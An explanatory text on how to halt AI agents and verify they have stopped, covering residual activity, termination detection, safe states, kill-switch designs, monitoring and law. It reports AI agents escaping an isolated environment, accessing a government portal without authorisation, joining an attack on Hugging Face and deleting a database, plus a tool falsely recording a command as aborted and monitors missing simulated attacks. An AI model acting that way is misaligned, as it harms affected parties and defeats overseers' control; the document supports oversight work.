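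Some checks can miss errors because they rely on the same assumptions as the work they examine. *An LLM-Orchestrated Agent for Directional-Coupler Design with Self-Consistent Eigenmode and FDTD Validation* (Biswas, De and Islam, 2026) describes an agent that designs a component for splitting light evenly between two outputs. A language model proposes dimensions, and ordinary code decides whether the design meets the target. In the final simulation, 49.8 per cent of the light crossed over, against a target of 50. But the design and the simulation used the same simplified two-dimensional physics. Biswas and colleagues say the result shows agreement within that physics model and does not predict how a manufactured device would behave.

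Liu states a similar limit for certificates. A certificate shows that the log supports the answer, provided that the list of requirements is adequate and the log is accurate, but not that the answer is true or that acting on it is safe. The fraudulent refund could produce a flawless certificate, because the payment service did send £40 and the email did go out. Those records don't show whether the person who asked for the money had bought the kettle.

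The shop could add a second model that looks for signs of fraud, such as a new card number, and require both the ordinary checks and this model to approve. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that such a combination never accepts a bad result that the ordinary checks alone would reject. A fraudster who gets past the second model therefore gains nothing beyond what the ordinary checks already allow, but the model may reject some honest customers who have changed banks.

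## What can continue after the controller has halted

A halted controller starts no further model or tool calls, but work it started earlier or handed to other programs may continue. The processes, scheduled jobs, delegated work and outside effects that continue after the halt are called residual activity. They do not break the termination guarantee, which covers only the controller.

### What the refund agent can leave behind

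Suppose the refund agent's controller halts at 2 p.m. on a busy day. Any of the following could still be under way:

| Left behind | Example | How to end it |
|---|---|---|
| A payment already sent | The payment service has accepted a £40 refund and will pay it tonight | Ask the service to cancel, if it still can |
| A background process | A script is still searching 5,000 old orders for duplicate refunds | Kill the script and everything it started |
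| A scheduled email | The mail service will send "your refund is on its way" at 9 a.m. | Delete the scheduled message |
| A helper agent | A helper on another server is still investigating a disputed delivery | Stop the helper's own controller |
| Saved instructions | A note in the agent's memory file reads "refund cracked kettles without a photo" | Remove the note before the next run reads it |
| A job that starts on silence | A watchdog program restarts the agent if no signal arrives for five minutes | Disable the watchdog before stopping the agent |

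A shared step budget would stop the helper when the steps ran out. If a clerk stopped the main agent before then, the helper could keep running.

The saved note is easy to miss because a search for live processes would find nothing, and the note would take effect only when the next run read it. The halt itself triggers the watchdog. Programmers install watchdogs to restart crashed services automatically, so one can undo a stop without anyone intending harm. The step limit doesn't prevent this if each restart begins a new count.

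Leftover processes also turn up in practice. In 15 of 88 single-task runs of Crewroom, Joshi found that processes started by tools were still alive one second after the program had exited. He did not measure how long they lasted, so some may have ended a moment later.

### A stop that let the command run on

Joshi's checklist for builders includes a card on what should happen when a person presses Stop. It has five clauses, which he tagged according to the evidence from Crewroom:

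| After a stop | Status |
|---|---|
| (a) No tool starts and no request goes to the model | Tested |
| (b) The program withdraws every open request for approval | Tested |
| (c) Helpers stop and report who stopped them | Tested |
| (d) The model later receives only true statements about what happened | Open |
| (e) The program runs its closing routines and exits with the correct code | Open |

"Tested" means that a test of the clause existed in Crewroom and passed, which doesn't show that the clause holds in other programs. Clauses (d) and (e) are open because Joshi's own runs disproved them.

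In each of those three runs, he pressed Ctrl-C four seconds into a 30-second command. Crewroom immediately recorded the command as "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished. Crewroom waited for it and exited after about 30 seconds with code 0, which by convention means success. No new request went to the model, so clause (a) held, but Crewroom failed the checklist item as a whole.

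The false record could do more damage than the delay. If the command had been a refund, the record would show it as aborted, and a later run might pay it again.

None of the five clauses requires a running command to end. As with commands that outlast their time limit, Joshi lets the builder either kill the command or leave it running in the background, as long as the program tells the model. His recommended test for the card is stricter because it also checks that no child process is still alive.

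The first two clauses are also harder to satisfy than they look. If a controller checks for a stop only once per step, a tool can start between the check and the stop. Checking before every tool call and every request to the model closes that gap. If an approval request is left on the screen, a clerk who clicks "Allow" after the stop may also set off the action. One of Joshi's stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and he found no cause.

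A forced kill worked better at stopping the running command. When Joshi killed Crewroom outright during a 30-second command, the command stopped too in all three runs. But a program killed this way can't clean up first, so any work it had half finished stays that way.

### Shutting down everything the agent started

Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, proposes a procedure called coordinated shutdown for ending an agent's run together with its residual activity. The proposal concerns agents under test, which may behave in ways that nobody has seen before, but most of it would suit the shop as well:

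1. During the run, the system records all the work that each agent starts or delegates, including scheduled tasks and the permissions they use. The agents must not be able to change these records.
2. When a stop is due, the shutdown program first disables any job that the agent's silence would trigger.
3. It then stops the agent, cancels running and pending tasks, disables schedules and revokes access.
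4. It disables saved instructions and changed settings that could restart the work. If other agents have already acted on them, that work may have to stop too.
5. A separate verifier checks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access.

The order of the second and third steps matters, as the watchdog example shows. If the agent provides a service that must not be interrupted, a trusted replacement must take over before the agent stops. The verifier comes last because checking must not delay an urgent stop.

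Revoking access gives some protection when the records are incomplete. A forgotten script on the shop's server may keep running, but it can't issue refunds if its payment credentials no longer work.

The verifier must be separate because a program's own report can be wrong. Crewroom reported that a command had been aborted while it was still running, and checking the list of running processes would have exposed the error. Lu argues that such checks are feasible even for very capable agents, because checking whether a process is running is easier than solving the agent's task. But a successful check confirms only the conditions it covered. A list of processes on the shop's server won't show an email that the mail company is due to send in the morning.

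Lu describes a design but reports no experiment, so it is not yet known how often the design would miss something. It mainly requires good records. Where they are incomplete, the shutdown may have to interrupt unrelated work to be sure of stopping everything it should.

The procedure can also stop only what the evaluator still controls. If an agent has changed another organisation's system or sent information outside, shutting the agent down may not reverse the effects. For the shop, these include £40 that has reached a stranger's bank account and a customer's address that has been emailed out. Lu concludes that this makes preventing such effects more important.

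### How to tell that nothing is still running

A verifier can find every agent in a group idle before the group's work is over. Suppose it checks the refund agent at 2:00:00 and finds it idle. At 2:00:01, the delivery helper sends the refund agent a message, "parcel damaged, please refund", and finishes. At 2:00:02, the verifier finds the helper idle too. Both observations are correct, but the refund agent is about to start work again. Checking both agents at the same instant wouldn't reveal this if the message was still in transit.

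*A Fault-Tolerant Version of Safra's Termination Detection Algorithm* (Fokkink, Karlos and Tatman, 2026) counts a distributed computation as terminated only when every participant is idle and no message is in transit. This is hard to detect because no participant can see all the others and all the messages at once.

Dijkstra and Scholten (1979) solved this for computations that begin at one point and spread as participants pass work to each other. In their method, the receiver of each message must eventually return a signal to its sender. Each participant keeps two numbers. "Owed" is the number of messages it has received minus the signals it has returned, and "awaited" is the number of messages it has sent minus the signals it has got back. A participant with work still to hand out must keep at least one signal owed. Otherwise the rule is:

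```
a participant may return a signal if
    owed > 1,  or  owed = 1 and awaited = 0
```

It can't return its last signal while it is waiting for anyone else.

Suppose the shop's main controller gives a case to the refund agent, which asks the delivery helper for information, which in turn asks a fraud helper. Each pair in the table shows signals owed and signals awaited:

| Event | Main controller | Refund agent | Delivery helper | Fraud helper |
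|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main controller assigns the case | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Refund agent asks delivery helper | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Delivery helper asks fraud helper | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Fraud helper signals | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Delivery helper signals | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Refund agent signals | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

When the main controller awaits nothing, the whole computation has finished. The count includes messages in transit, because the sender adds one to "awaited" as soon as it sends a message.

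The method also requires each participant to send its last signal to whoever woke it. Suppose the two helpers have sent each other questions. The delivery helper must now send one signal to the refund agent and one to the fraud helper. If it signaled the refund agent first, the refund agent could report that everything was finished, and the main controller would have no signals left to wait for while the helpers kept giving each other work. The rule requires the delivery helper to signal the fraud helper first, because the refund agent woke it.

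Dijkstra and Scholten proved that when the main controller is waiting for nothing, the computation has ended. The links from each busy participant to the one that woke it form a tree with the main controller at the root. If the main controller is waiting for nothing, the tree has no branches, so no participant is busy.

The other theorem is that the main controller will find out that the work has ended within a bounded number of steps after it ends. The proof resembles the one for the step counter. Once no more messages are sent, every signal lowers the total number of signals owed, which cannot fall below zero, so the signals must stop. At that point each participant owes no more than it awaits, since otherwise it could still send another signal under the rule. But the totals owed and awaited across the system are equal, so the two numbers are equal for every participant. The main controller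 owes nothing, so it awaits nothing.

These proofs assume that every participant follows the rules and reports truthfully. Each participant applies the rules to itself, and the method does not detect one that signals too early. Crewroom's "aborted before completion" would have been such a signal. The shop can reduce this risk by having each agent's controller, rather than its model, do the counting, but it cannot inspect an agent that a courier company runs.

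Participants must also never start work unprompted. A mail service that sends an email at 9 a.m. breaks this assumption, because it acts without receiving a new message. The shop can repair the method by treating a scheduled email as unfinished work and withholding the signal until the email has gone out or a clerk has cancelled it. The method only detects that work has ended and does not make it end. Dijkstra and Scholten assume that each participant sends finitely many messages, which a builder would have to ensure with limits.

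If a helper crashes, its signal never arrives and the main controller waits forever. That is better than wrongly reporting that all work has stopped, but it leaves the shop without an answer. Fokkink and colleagues note that detecting termination despite crashes generally requires a perfect failure detector, which eventually detects every crash and never reports a slow participant as crashed. Such a detector can be built if network delays and processing times have known upper limits and clock drift is bounded. Services reached over the internet rarely come with such limits.

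One algorithm for checking that all work has stopped passes a token around a ring of participants. Each participant forwards the token only when idle, and the token adds up the messages sent and received. An automated search through the possible states later revealed a subtle bug in an earlier published version. Specialists had made that mistake in a short algorithm written only for this check, so a builder who improvises a shutdown check should probably expect to make mistakes too.

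### A migration cut off halfway

A safe state is one in which a system can be left stopped without causing harm. A halt can easily leave a system in an unsafe state, even if a check correctly finds that everything has stopped.

Suppose the shop asks an agent to move 12,000 order records to a new database. In each step, the agent copies 200 records and then deletes them from the old database, so the job needs 60 steps. The controller halts after 50 steps, with 10,000 records in the new database and 2,000 in the old one. If the shop's staff use the new database, they will tell customers who ask for refunds on the other 2,000 orders that those orders don't exist.

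A halt in the middle of a step can be worse. If it comes after the agent copies 200 orders but before it deletes the originals, the orders exist in both databases. A refund recorded in one won't appear in the other, so the customer may be refunded twice.

Database transactions are designed to avoid half-finished changes. If the program dies partway through one, the database rolls back to its state before the transaction. But an ordinary transaction covers only one database. And even if each batch is wrapped in a transaction, the migration is left unfinished if the program stops after 50 batches.

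The shop could instead arrange the work so that a halt does little harm at any point. The agent first copies all 12,000 records without deleting any. A program compares the two databases, and one small change then switches the staff to the new one. The old records are deleted a week later. If the controller halts before the switch, the shop carries on with a complete old database and loses only time. Orders that arrive during the copying must also reach both databases.

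### Actions that need a second action to undo them

No database can roll back a payment that another company has made. Once £40 has reached a customer's account, the shop can only take a compensating action, such as asking for the money back. For a mistaken email, it can send a correction. Neither action restores the earlier situation, because the customer has read the first email and may have spent the money.

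A compensating action can also fail. A halted controller can't carry one out because it starts no tool calls. The controller must therefore compensate before it halts, using steps reserved for that work, or a person or another program must take over.

Whoever takes over has to know what happened. Suppose the controller sends a refund request and crashes before the reply arrives. The refund may or may not have gone through, and a new run that repeats the request without checking might pay it twice. Joshi's rule is to log any call with side effects before the tool starts, and to log each result before showing it. After a crash, a logged call without a result is treated as "outcome unknown, check before repeating". Crewroom followed this rule in all three runs that Joshi killed outright. The shop's next run would therefore check the refund with the payment service before doing anything else.

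### Immediate stops in machines and vehicles

Engineers who build industrial machines have long distinguished between ways of stopping them. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, part of a robot maker's manual, lists three from the international standard IEC 60204-1:

| Category | What the machine does | Rough equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power immediately | Kill the controller and its tools at once |
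| 1 | Stops in a controlled way, then loses power | Finish or undo the current operation, then end the run and revoke access |
| 2 | Stops in a controlled way and keeps power | Pause the run and keep its connections open |

Cutting the power to a crane that holds its load with an electromagnet would drop the load. *Stop and emergency stop function*, a guide by the drive manufacturer Kollmorgen, requires an emergency stop to cut power as fast as possible "without causing any further hazards" or to bring dangerous movement to a controlled stop. It also requires that a reset not restart the machine. Agents can break the equivalent rule. Joshi lists a case in which a marker meant for crash recovery survives a deliberate stop, so the program resumes the stopped work the next time it starts.

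Driverless taxis can strand passengers in traffic if they stop without regard to where they are. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026), more than 100 of the Chinese company Baidu's robotaxis halted because of what the police called a "system malfunction". Each car's log would show a successful halt, but some cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, and some passengers were afraid to get out. One passenger saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. The police reported no injuries.

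On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and Waymo robotaxis got stuck at intersections. The Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) gives the company's explanation. The cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that the replies came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

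Stopping to ask a person is a sensible rule for one car on an ordinary day, but it works badly when one event makes hundreds of cars stop at once. The shop could face the same problem if its payment service failed and 100 refund agents all paused to wait for the same clerk.

### Steering to a safe action

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) argues that blocking an agent's action is not always safe, since an agent that refuses to steer a fast car away from an obstacle causes a crash. The paper proposes replacing a dangerous action with a safe one, using what control engineers call a safety filter. The filter needs a monitor that predicts whether an action will lead to failure later, and a fallback policy that takes over when the monitor predicts failure.

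To judge a situation, the method considers how close the system would come to failure if the agent did everything possible to avoid it:

```
V = the maximum, over all ways of acting,
    of the smallest distance to failure at any later time
```

If V is negative, failure can no longer be avoided. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If braking is its only option, V is 10 when an obstacle is 50 metres away and turns negative when the obstacle is closer than 40 metres. A monitor that looks only one second ahead would raise the alarm at 20 metres, and the car would brake but still hit the obstacle at about 14 metres per second. The monitor must therefore intervene while the fallback can still work.

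Pandya and colleagues trained a small, one-billion-parameter language model as such a filter for a simulated car. The car received a text description of its surroundings and could steer left, right or straight ahead. When the filter did all the driving, it reached the goal safely in 77.3 per cent of runs and failed in 18.8 per cent. GPT-4o without special training reached the goal in 31.7 per cent, and a comparison filter with direct access to the simulator's data reached it in 85.2 per cent.

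They also used the filter to correct other models' driving and compared it with a monitor that could only stop. The stopping monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because it switched off the simulation before the crash. It reached the goal no more often than the unprotected models. A real car would keep moving after the agent was switched off, so this failure rate is weak evidence of safety on the road. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the stopping monitor, because the simulated car had no brakes.

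The same applies when nothing is physically moving. In a simulated online shop, an agent had to bring a customer's basket below $50 before the checkout closed. If the agent had halted, a basket that was still too expensive would have gone through. The filter succeeded with seven of eight starting baskets, while the same small model without the training succeeded with five. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, with no special training, but eight baskets are too few to rank the methods.

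The filter does not guarantee recovery. In the driving test, it identified only 56 per cent of the actions from which its fallback would fail to recover, and wrongly treated the rest as recoverable. Training it also required a fixed definition of failure and a simulator that reliably shows which outcomes are harmful, and builders have neither for most office work.

The refund agent can use a simpler procedure because its safe state is easy to describe. Every refund has a known outcome, and the shop hasn't emailed anyone a promise of money it hasn't sent. When the run has to end, ordinary code can hold back unsent emails, check with the payment service about any refund without a recorded result, and pass the case to a clerk. This clean-up needs its own time limit, or the run could hang during it. Three calls of at most 60 seconds each would add three minutes to the longest possible run. If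 the payment service doesn't respond in that time, the controller has to halt with the refund still marked "unknown", and the clerk has to find out whether the £40 was sent.

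## Stopping a running agent on command

The refund agent's step limit takes effect whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. A stop order, which ends a particular run before its limit, works only if a person or a monitor first detects that something is wrong. Someone must then decide to stop the run, and a mechanism must enforce the decision. The agent stays active throughout:

```
time active after going wrong = detection + decision + enforcement
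```

When a company promises that it can stop an agent within so many seconds, the figure usually covers only enforcement.

Suppose the refund agent starts sending £20 to the same stranger every 30 seconds, one refund per step, and the shop has no cap on total refunds. A monitoring program raises an alert after five minutes, a clerk decides to stop the run two minutes later, and the controller halts it within ten seconds. By then the agent has sent 14 refunds worth £280. If the clerk is at lunch for 40 minutes, the step limit ends the run first, after 25 minutes and 50 refunds worth £1,000. A stop order reduces the loss here only if detection, decision and enforcement together take less than 25 minutes.

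### A run that continued after the alarm

On 20 September 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. A monitor raised an alert about 12 minutes later according to CIOL, an Indian technology magazine, or about 15 minutes later according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. A human reviewer responded about three minutes after the alert, but the run continued until someone stopped it by hand, about two and a half hours after the alert. According to OpenAI, quoted by NDTV, the run "did not stop automatically as expected", which left people unsure whether they should stop it.

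The published timings don't show how much of the two and a half hours was spent deciding to stop the run and how much was spent enforcing that decision. OpenAI's mention of confusion suggests that deciding took most of the time. Staff who expect an automatic stop may wait for it, and if the run continues, they may conclude that it is allowed. An automatic stop that fails silently could therefore cause a longer delay than having no automatic stop.

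To get a sense of scale, suppose an agent makes one tool call every five seconds. (This rate is only an illustration, not a measurement from the September run.)

| Period | Length | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| From the outside contact to the alert | 12 min | 144 |
| From the alert to the reviewer's response | 3 min | 36 |
| From the alert to the end of the run | 2.5 h | 1,800 |
| Longest enforcement delay in OpenAI's later system | 35 s | 7 |

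At this rate, the agent would have made 1,944 calls between the contact and the end of the run. If the reviewer had ordered a stop on first seeing the alert and enforcement had taken 35 seconds, the agent would have made 187. Instant enforcement would have prevented only seven of those calls.

### Getting someone to decide

A working stop button doesn't help if nobody presses it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts a February 2026 accident at a Massachusetts station in which an escalator caught a man's shirt and tightened it around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. The hazard was visible and nobody needed permission to act, whereas a person watching an AI agent may not understand the log, or may not know whether they have the authority to end an expensive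 run.

Perez argues that a means of stopping is an institutional practice as well as a device. Someone has to decide what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence is enough to justify it and whose knowledge counts. The shop has to decide in advance whether a new clerk may stop a run alone, and whether a suspicious card number is enough reason to stop one.

The shop also has to decide what happens if nobody responds to an alert. In August 2026, OpenAI said it expected teams to pause the activity if nobody had shown the alert to be false within 30 minutes. If people follow it, that would limit the decision to 30 minutes, or 360 calls at the rate above. The September run continued for five times that long after its alert, though the expectation may not have applied to it. A timer in the controller would be more reliable, because the controller can enforce the rule that no step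 begins more than 30 minutes after an alert that nobody has cleared. That rule is a safety property, whereas "someone eventually reviews the alert" is a liveness property.

A monitor can also make the decision itself. In OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the safeguards for a long-running model that staff used internally include a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user. This removes the wait for a person, but it also interrupts innocent work. Suppose 200 of the shop's 200,000 yearly requests are fraudulent, and a monitor flags 90 per cent of the fraudulent ones and 1 per cent of the honest ones:

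```
fraudulent requests flagged:     200 × 0.90 =   180
honest requests flagged:     199,800 × 0.01 = 1,998
share of alerts that are real: 180 / 2,178  ≈   8 per cent
```

The shop would get about six alerts a day, and more than nine in ten would involve honest customers. Ending every flagged run would be unfair to those customers, but pausing each one for a few minutes while a clerk checks it is acceptable. The shop could therefore let the monitor pause runs and let a clerk decide whether to end or resume them. The controller should bring a run to a safe state before pausing it.

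### Problems that no monitor notices

Monitors miss many attacks. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks for its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the miss rate may not apply to misbehaviour in general. The nonprofit METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. Anthropic has since fixed only some of them.

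Even when a monitor notices an event, it may misjudge how serious it is. After the September run, OpenAI found similar cases that its monitoring had not rated as severely as it should have. Mediafax reports that in some of them, the agent's failure to find the information it wanted counted as a sign that it had not reached an outside service, although it had. In a separate case on 18 June, an agent looking up public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. OpenAI identified this only on 11 August, 54 days later. (Australian officials said that the agent had accessed no individual's personal data.)

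Early warnings do not always prompt a response. In its technical report on the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself without knowing its source, and Perez notes that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

If nobody detects a problem, nobody sends a stop order, so better enforcement of such orders won't help. The run continues until the model finishes, something breaks or a limit takes effect. Even good monitoring therefore doesn't replace a step limit.

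### How Control Room stops a job

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced a system for the enforcement part. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can cut off their access to models. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the sequence, which amounts to five steps:

1. A researcher starts a program, which OpenAI calls a workload. It registers with Control Room and receives a job identifier. If the work involves agents, the job must have an approved safety case, which is a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run.
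2. Whenever the workload wants output from a model, it sends a request with the identifier to an inference engine, the system that runs the model.
3. The engine asks Control Room whether the job is still authorised, and produces the output only if it is.
4. If a person or a monitor orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
5. When the engine next checks the job, Control Room denies permission and the engine refuses the request.

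The main advantage of this design is that stopping doesn't depend on the workload, which corresponds to the controller in the refund agent. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), OpenAI considered research workloads unsuitable for critical protections because many teams write them and change them often. The inference engines have fewer and more uniform code paths. The 62 exits in Joshi's main loop show how difficult it would be to build a dependable stop into each workload.

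Like the refund agent's step counter, Control Room works only if every path to the model passes through its check. The check runs at the model's end rather than in the workload, so if a forgotten retry loop keeps sending requests after a stop, each one fails.

The identifier also lets OpenAI stop one workload without affecting other jobs. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* notes that one workload may use several models or engines, which all receive the same identifier, so one order stops them all. A company that can't separate its users this way has to stop more than it intended. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic had no way to sort users by nationality, Perez explains, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

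### Where the 35 seconds come from

OpenAI says a job can make progress for at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives a stop instruction. The delay comes from caching. Checking with Control Room on every request would create too much traffic, so an engine stores a permission and reuses it for a while. If a stop instruction arrives just after an engine has stored a permission, the engine can keep serving the job until that permission expires.

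A cache of this kind gives a provable bound. Suppose permissions last L seconds and a stop takes effect in the central service at time t:

```
1. An engine produces output only under a permission
   that is at most L seconds old.
2. After time t, the service issues no permission for the job.
3. Any permission the job still has therefore dates from t or earlier,
   and expires by t + L.
4. No engine produces output for the job after t + L.
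```

The proof doesn't depend on what the model writes or on a stop message reaching the engines. If an engine receives no message, the permission expires. Like the step limit, the bound is a safety property.

If a job used one engine and the stop command came at a random moment, the average wait would be half the maximum. A job that uses ten engines, each with its own cache, stops fully only when the last permission expires. If the permissions started at independent random times, the average wait would be about 91 per cent of the maximum. The delay for large jobs should therefore be close to the full L seconds.

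OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero. An engine could check with the central service before every request, which would increase traffic, or the service could send each stop order to the engines immediately. If a stop order got lost, an engine might continue indefinitely, so a builder using the second method should keep the expiry times as a backup.

The proof also has assumptions that a builder must check. A stopped job must not be able to register again under a new identifier or borrow one from another job, just as an agent must not be able to get a fresh step counter by sending itself a message. An engine that checks at the start of a request must also either limit how long one reply can take or check again while the model is writing. All output must come from engines that make the check. OpenAI continuously checks for engines that bypass the system, according to CIOL,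 but no independent assessment has established that it has closed every such route.

### If Control Room itself fails

The builder has to decide in advance what the engines do if the central stopping service crashes, loses its network connection or comes under attack. If they carry on without authorisation, the design is fail-open, and anyone who can disable the service can also disable the stop. Control Room is fail-closed, meaning that engines that can't obtain authorisation refuse all requests until the service returns.

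The difference between fail-open and fail-closed systems is greatest when the agent itself might cause the fault. Suppose the service is down 0.1 per cent of the time. If its failures had nothing to do with the agents, a fail-open system would miss about one stop order in 1,000. If an agent could take the service down, the service would fail exactly when someone needed to stop that agent. In a fail-closed system, taking the service down would cut off the agent's own access to the model.

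Refusing all requests has drawbacks. If the service is down 0.1 per cent of the time, research jobs will be unable to use a model for a total of nearly nine hours a year, and an outsider who wanted to halt the company's research would need to attack only that service. An outage would also stop every job at about the same time, including any that are halfway through an operation. Waymo's cars had a related problem during the San Francisco power cut, when many of them waited for help at once. Staff who lose work to outages may also be tempted to build a way around the check. These drawbacks seem acceptable for dangerous research, but a hospital might decide differently about an agent that patients depend on.

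According to the news site The Insider, the fail-closed rule already applied to research on OpenAI's most advanced models at the time of the announcement, and the company planned to extend it to other research within days. Control Room doesn't cover ChatGPT or OpenAI's other public services, which OpenAI says run on more centralised systems with existing ways to take a model offline.

### What a stopped job can still do

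When Control Room stops a job, the workload's own code can keep running. It can't get another reply through the engines, but it may still carry out the tool calls in a reply it has already received. If the refund agent's last reply contained 20 refund calls, the controller could send all 20 after the stop. A helper that used another company's model would still get replies from that model, and other remaining activity, such as a scheduled email, would continue until the shop ended it separately. Axios describes MuleSoft's "Agent Kill Switch", a commercial product that targets the resources agents need.

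Stopping an agent also does not undo what it has already done. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so in nine seconds with one call, so a 35-second stop would have come too late even if someone had ordered it when the call began. About 700 agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face. If each made one tool call every five seconds, they would make about 4,900 calls in the 35 seconds before a stop took full effect.

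CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published independent tests of the system under different conditions, or figures on how often it has stopped jobs and how many of those stops were false alarms. The 35-second maximum is therefore the company's own claim. The system's design makes it plausible but doesn't prove that every engine complies. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not established that Control Room alone would have prevented the earlier incidents. In September, the system could have shortened the run only after a person or a working automatic rule had ordered a stop.

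### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the best-known legal duty on stopping, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it through a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". The article sets no time limit for stopping. Perez observes that such requirements rarely specify who may stop a system and when, what counts as a safe state, or who is accountable if nobody acts.

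The duty applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, so the shop's refund agent would probably fall outside it. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

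The United States has no comparable federal duty. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, according to Lieu's office, after the attack on Hugging Face. By early October, Congress had not enacted it or any other general law on stopping AI systems, according to Perez. An executive order from June doesn't specify who may order a company to halt a deployed model, and state laws mostly require companies to report, assess or disclose risks. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required the capability for a "full shutdown".

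The June order to Anthropic, which used export controls, shows that a government can stop a model without such a law. Anthropic objected that this power should rest on a transparent statutory process. It restored access in stages after training a filter that blocked the demonstrated way around the model's safeguards. Perez points out that existing stopping rules barely address how to decide what evidence is enough to restart a model.

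Official guidance can fill some of the gaps, but it does not create a legal duty. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends that organisations have mechanisms for switching off systems that depart from their intended use, and that they assign responsibility for doing so. The second recommendation applies directly to the September case, in which the alert reached a person but people were unsure what to do next.

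Perez examined 40 laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding stopping requirements. None fully explains how several parties should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve or when the system may resume.

He also had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 that remained after filtering, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, people mostly lacked the technical means in incidents involving physical harm or agents, and the legal or institutional authority in those involving informational, economic or societal harm. The 80 per cent probably overstates how often stopping fails, because a system that someone stops before it does harm is unlikely to appear among reported incidents.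 The finding about what people lacked is more useful to lawmakers, because a new power to order a stop would do little for an agent that nobody can technically interrupt.

Perez proposes that anyone in a position to halt an agent, such as the company that runs the model or the service that hosts the tools, should have a duty to maintain the ability to do so. He also wants authorities to have emergency powers over computing infrastructure, and regulators and independent evaluators to have access to the evidence that would justify a stop. He calls for backups that don't depend on AI, in case a stop fails.

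### Testing the whole chain

Requiring that an agent can be stopped does not show that the stop works. The shop could install a button, train the clerks and write down who may press it, and still find that a stop order takes an hour to take effect. In September, OpenAI had a monitor, a reviewer and an expected automatic stop, but the run continued.

The shop can find out by holding a stand-down drill, in which staff have to stop a harmless test run as if it were dangerous. Without warning the clerk on duty, the shop has a test agent issue suspicious refunds through a dummy payment account. It then records the times of the first bad refund, the alert, the clerk's order and the last activity of any kind. The gaps between them are the detection, decision and enforcement times, so the shop can see which one needs work. The time of the last activity should come from a separate verifier, not the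 controller's own report.

The shop would learn little from drills on a quiet Tuesday morning about how well it could stop agents during a night shift or on a day when 100 misbehave together. Some drills should take the stopping service offline to confirm that it fails closed. The shop should announce that drills take place, but not when, and tell clerks to treat every alert as real. Otherwise, clerks may start to dismiss alerts as tests.

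Suppose the shop holds one drill a week for a year, and all 52 end within five minutes of the first bad refund. By the same calculation as for the 3,000 clean refund tests, the failure rate could still be as high as

```
1 − 0.05^(1/52) ≈ 0.056, or about 5.6 per cent
```

This is a weak guarantee for a year's work. Enforcement is much easier to test, because a program can start a dummy job, order a stop and measure the time until the last output, then repeat the test thousands of times without interrupting anyone. The shop can then save its surprise drills for testing detection and decision. Even a perfect record would apply only to agents that behave like the test agent, and an agent that tried to avoid being stopped might behave differently.

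## Whether the agent obeys a request to stop

Control Room refuses requests from a stopped job, whatever the model writes. If a clerk instead types "please stop" into the refund conversation, the agent stops only if the model responds by ending the job. Stopping when asked is called shutdown compliance, and no termination guarantee covers it because it depends on the model's output.

### Asking and not asking

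The shop could build either kind of stop into its controller:

```
asking:
    if a stop order has arrived:
        reply = model(text + "Stop now.")
        if reply is "I stop": return "stopped"

not asking:
    if a stop order has arrived: return "stopped"
```

In the first version, the run ends early only if the model gives a specific reply. After any other reply, such as "I'll finish this refund first", the run continues toward its 50-step limit. The halting proof still holds, but it doesn't show that the stop order has any effect. The second version doesn't require a reply from the model, so the order takes effect at the controller's next check.

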